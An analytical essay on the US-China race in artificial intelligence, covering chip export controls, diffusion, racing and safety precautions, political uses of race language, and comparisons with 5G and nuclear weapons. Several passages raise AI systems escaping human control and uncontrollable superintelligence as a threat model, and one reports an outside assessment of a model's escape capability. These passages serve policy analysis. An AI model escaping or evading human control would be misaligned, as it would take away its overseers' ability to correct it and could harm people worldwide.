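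Defenders of the controls can reply that China can work harder without catching up. Huawei's new phone chips, for example, still lagged behind the best foreign ones. If Bessent is right about the chip gap, the controls may have both made China try harder and kept it behind.

Chinese firms have also been able to get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a rule meant to stop this, issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Data centres abroad that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify who is using their chips. Exporters also need additional licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Senators have also proposed tracking individual chips and compelling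 the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

Supporters of the controls on chip exports can argue that China would be closer to the United States by now without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the need to keep closing loopholes is some reason to doubt that such controls alone can secure a long lead.

American policy has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues regard the decision to allow H200 sales as a sign that the government has not fully committed to a race. In November, Trump suggested that, to avoid upsetting relations with China, his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company that the authorities suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Alternately loosening and tightening controls may be the worst approach for a government that wants to stay ahead, because Chinese firms learn that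 they need their own chips but still have time to use American ones.

The lesson that laggards make an extra effort probably fits China's motivation. Whether that effort succeeds depends on how quickly China can turn money and engineers into computing power, and the Soviet experience with chips suggests this could be slow.

### Getting there first or using it widely

Ding's argument that a country gains most by spreading a technology widely has support among people who expect AI to follow the pattern of electricity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls one version of this expectation the replacement doctrine. Its supporters think AI will take over much human work without overturning the world economy or the military balance. The political scientists James Fearon and Paul Scharre point out that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement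 and production before it changes anything.

On this view, a short lead in models matters little. A hospital that learns to use the previous model well will gain more than one that buys the newest model and doesn't change how it works. China's AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, could then matter more than how its models rank on benchmarks.

The strongest objection concerns the use of AI in AI research. Factory owners had to reorganise their work before they gained much from electricity, but AI companies already have the computers, data and expert staff, so they can start using a better model almost at once. Rendall and colleagues think the important role AI coding agents now play in AI engineering may be an early stage of AI speeding up its own development.

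AI could therefore spread slowly through hospitals and armies while its developers make very fast progress. Ding's lesson is probably a good guide to which country will become richer from current AI, but it is a poor guide to what happens if AI takes over most AI research, because one company could then make large gains without waiting for the rest of the economy.

### Racing and safety

Several formal models predict that rivals in a close race will take fewer precautions. Rendall and colleagues describe how this could happen with AI. A race leaves less time to solve the alignment problem, draws money away from safety research and makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to cooperate. It also encourages secrecy, so fewer outsiders can examine the risks.

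Having more developers makes this worse, because the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone, however careful the others are. Suppose ten developers each have a 2 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them will release such a system is about 18 per cent. A survey in 2020 found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, which would raise the chance to about 77 per cent. Real developers share methods and staff, so their mistakes would not be independent, and few of those projects could afford to build the most advanced systems.

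Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely because a large lead would let it slow down when the work became dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives this some support, since a leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumed China would not attack first and that Washington would spend its lead on safety, in which the Trump administration has shown little interest. The size of the lead also limits any pause, since a country that is three months ahead, for example, can stop for at most three months before its rival catches up.

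There is also some evidence that competing companies can become more careful. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report for only about 31 of them (3.6 per cent). She thinks leading Chinese companies have since begun to take safety more seriously. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included tests by independent evaluators. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. In September, China's government added loss of control to the risks in its AI safety framework.

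These steps are evidence against the common American argument that restraint is pointless because China will never show any. They do not prove that Chinese companies would give up a lead for safety, since publishing a report is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product. Thorbecke also suggests that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to be careful, since an AI system that nobody controls could threaten the party's own power.

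How well the lesson fits depends on who suffers from an accident. If a model leaks customers' data, its developer loses business, so competition may improve safety. If a system escaped human control, the whole world could suffer. The developer would bear only a small share of that harm but would keep the profit from moving quickly, so racing is most likely to weaken precautions against the largest risks.

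### Who gains from race language

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the AI arms race as a political tool for limiting regulation at home and weakening agreements abroad. One of its examples is US senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Trump's action plan promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. In 2018, the chairman of the FCC had similarly included the repeal of net neutrality in a plan for winning at 5G.

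Companies can profit from this language. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such actions would also help Meta against its Chinese competitors. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with special access to information exaggerated foreign threats because they stood to gain.

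Someone who profits from a claim may still be right. Rendall and colleagues accept that some people who promote the race believe in it. The scientists who warned Roosevelt about a German bomb had good reason to worry, even though some of them later worked on the American one. AI companies' interests also differ. Nvidia earns money by selling chips to China, so strict controls reduce its sales. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments connected with a proposed slowdown, which the Atlantic Council assessed in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Trump played down the calls to slow down.

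Safety warnings can also serve commercial interests. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) took a warning from Anthropic seriously but cautioned against using it to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. Rules that only the largest developers can afford to follow would protect those developers from new competitors.

The lesson fits AI well because governments rely on private companies for much of what they know about the most advanced systems. During the missile gap, the Air Force and its contractors stood to gain from high estimates, but the government could eventually check those estimates with its own satellites. The equivalent for AI would be independent experts who can test models before release.

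It is less clear whether race language changes what the public wants, though two recent surveys measured related opinions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers seven countries and finds more support for regulation among people who think AI is very risky and people who know more about it. Political ideology and trust in government made no difference. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about different military uses of AI.

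Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the effect of race language in a 2018 survey of American adults by showing it to some and not to others (*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, 2019). People who read a warning about the dangers of an arms race supported cooperation with China more strongly than higher spending on military AI, though many respondents supported both. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, so the answers might be different now. The evidence that politicians use the race as an argument against regulation is much stronger than the evidence that it persuades voters.

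### The case that AI is different

Some people think that none of these precedents will help much, because the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI could gain a permanent advantage. Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over most of the work of improving AI, which would speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. The leader would use its AI to develop new weapons, such as cyberattacks that stopped an enemy from retaliating, huge swarms of drones or effective missile defences. It could then force its rivals to stop their own AI programmes.

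A small lead in AI might become important if progress speeds up. Suppose that two countries follow the same path three months apart. If AI capability doubles every six months, the leader's systems are always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead makes them eight times as capable.

A rapid acceleration of technological progress is a serious possibility. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Many researchers have since come to expect AI to reach that level sooner.

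But each step in the argument could fail. Progress might slow again if AI research ran short of chips or electricity, or had to wait for the results of physical experiments. The laggard would then reach the leader's level three months later. To win permanently, the leader would have to turn its better AI into weapons and use them, or credibly threaten to, before the laggard caught up. Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed rival could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other sceptics expect spies to steal the leader's advances.

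The American atomic monopoly is the obvious historical objection to the dominance doctrine, since it lasted only four years and the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet programme. Supporters of the doctrine can answer that advanced AI could help to design its successor, whereas an atomic bomb does not help to design a better bomb. This difference weakens the precedent. But the United States held back partly for political reasons, and an American president with superintelligence would still have to decide whether to threaten a nuclear power.

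Rendall and colleagues also object that the winner might not control the superintelligence it had built, in which case countries would be racing for an advantage that none of them could keep. The belief in a decisive advantage is dangerous even if it is wrong, because a government that expects to lose permanently might attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon, because most leaders do not take superintelligence that seriously and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. They are less confident about what either country would do if it saw the other's AI begin to improve itself very quickly.

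### Where 5G fits and where nuclear weapons fit

AI resembles 5G in how companies make and sell it, and nuclear weapons in the harm that some experts fear from it.

| | 5G | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers | Private companies | Governments and their contractors | Private companies |
| Users | Anyone with a phone | Armed forces | Almost anyone, including armed forces |
| Supply chain | International | Mostly national | International, especially for chips |
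| Secrecy | Public standard | Secret designs | Some public models, some secret ones |
| Worst plausible accident | Network failure | Mass death across borders | Disputed, possibly a global catastrophe |

5G is the better guide to export controls and supply chains. An American AI company may depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch and Japanese machines. As with 5G, Washington's restrictions work only if other countries cooperate, and they also affect companies that other governments want to protect. But the United States is in a stronger position in AI. It had no major maker of 5G radio equipment, while its companies build some of the most advanced AI models and design the leading AI chips.

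The 5G comparison fails for AI risks that rival countries share. An AI system that escaped human control could harm people in both the United States and China, whichever country had built it, while a faulty mobile network mostly harms its own users. In this respect the two countries are more like the Cold War superpowers, which had a common interest in avoiding nuclear war even while they competed.

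Gibbons argues that the nuclear comparison can still mislead. She accepts that an American president can order a nuclear attack alone, much as the head of an AI company can make a decision that affects millions of people. But a president's order would kill people directly, within about half an hour. When a company releases a model, most of the harm would come later, from people who used it to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful technology to the general public.

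This difference affects the new channel for AI incidents, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens to a nuclear hotline. A nuclear hotline connects leaders who control the weapons they discuss, but an AI incident might begin in a company's data centre or with a criminal using a downloaded model. It might be days before either president knows about it. The channel will be useful only if companies report incidents to their governments quickly.

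Agreements to limit AI would also be harder to check than many nuclear ones. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. They could not agree, so they signed a treaty that still allowed underground tests, the hardest kind to detect. Even an underground test shakes the ground, but data centres look much alike from outside, whatever they are computing.

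Inspectors could watch the largest data centres and count advanced chips, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Limits based on counting chips might therefore stop working after some years. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even if limits on AI fail, because it would improve the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it.
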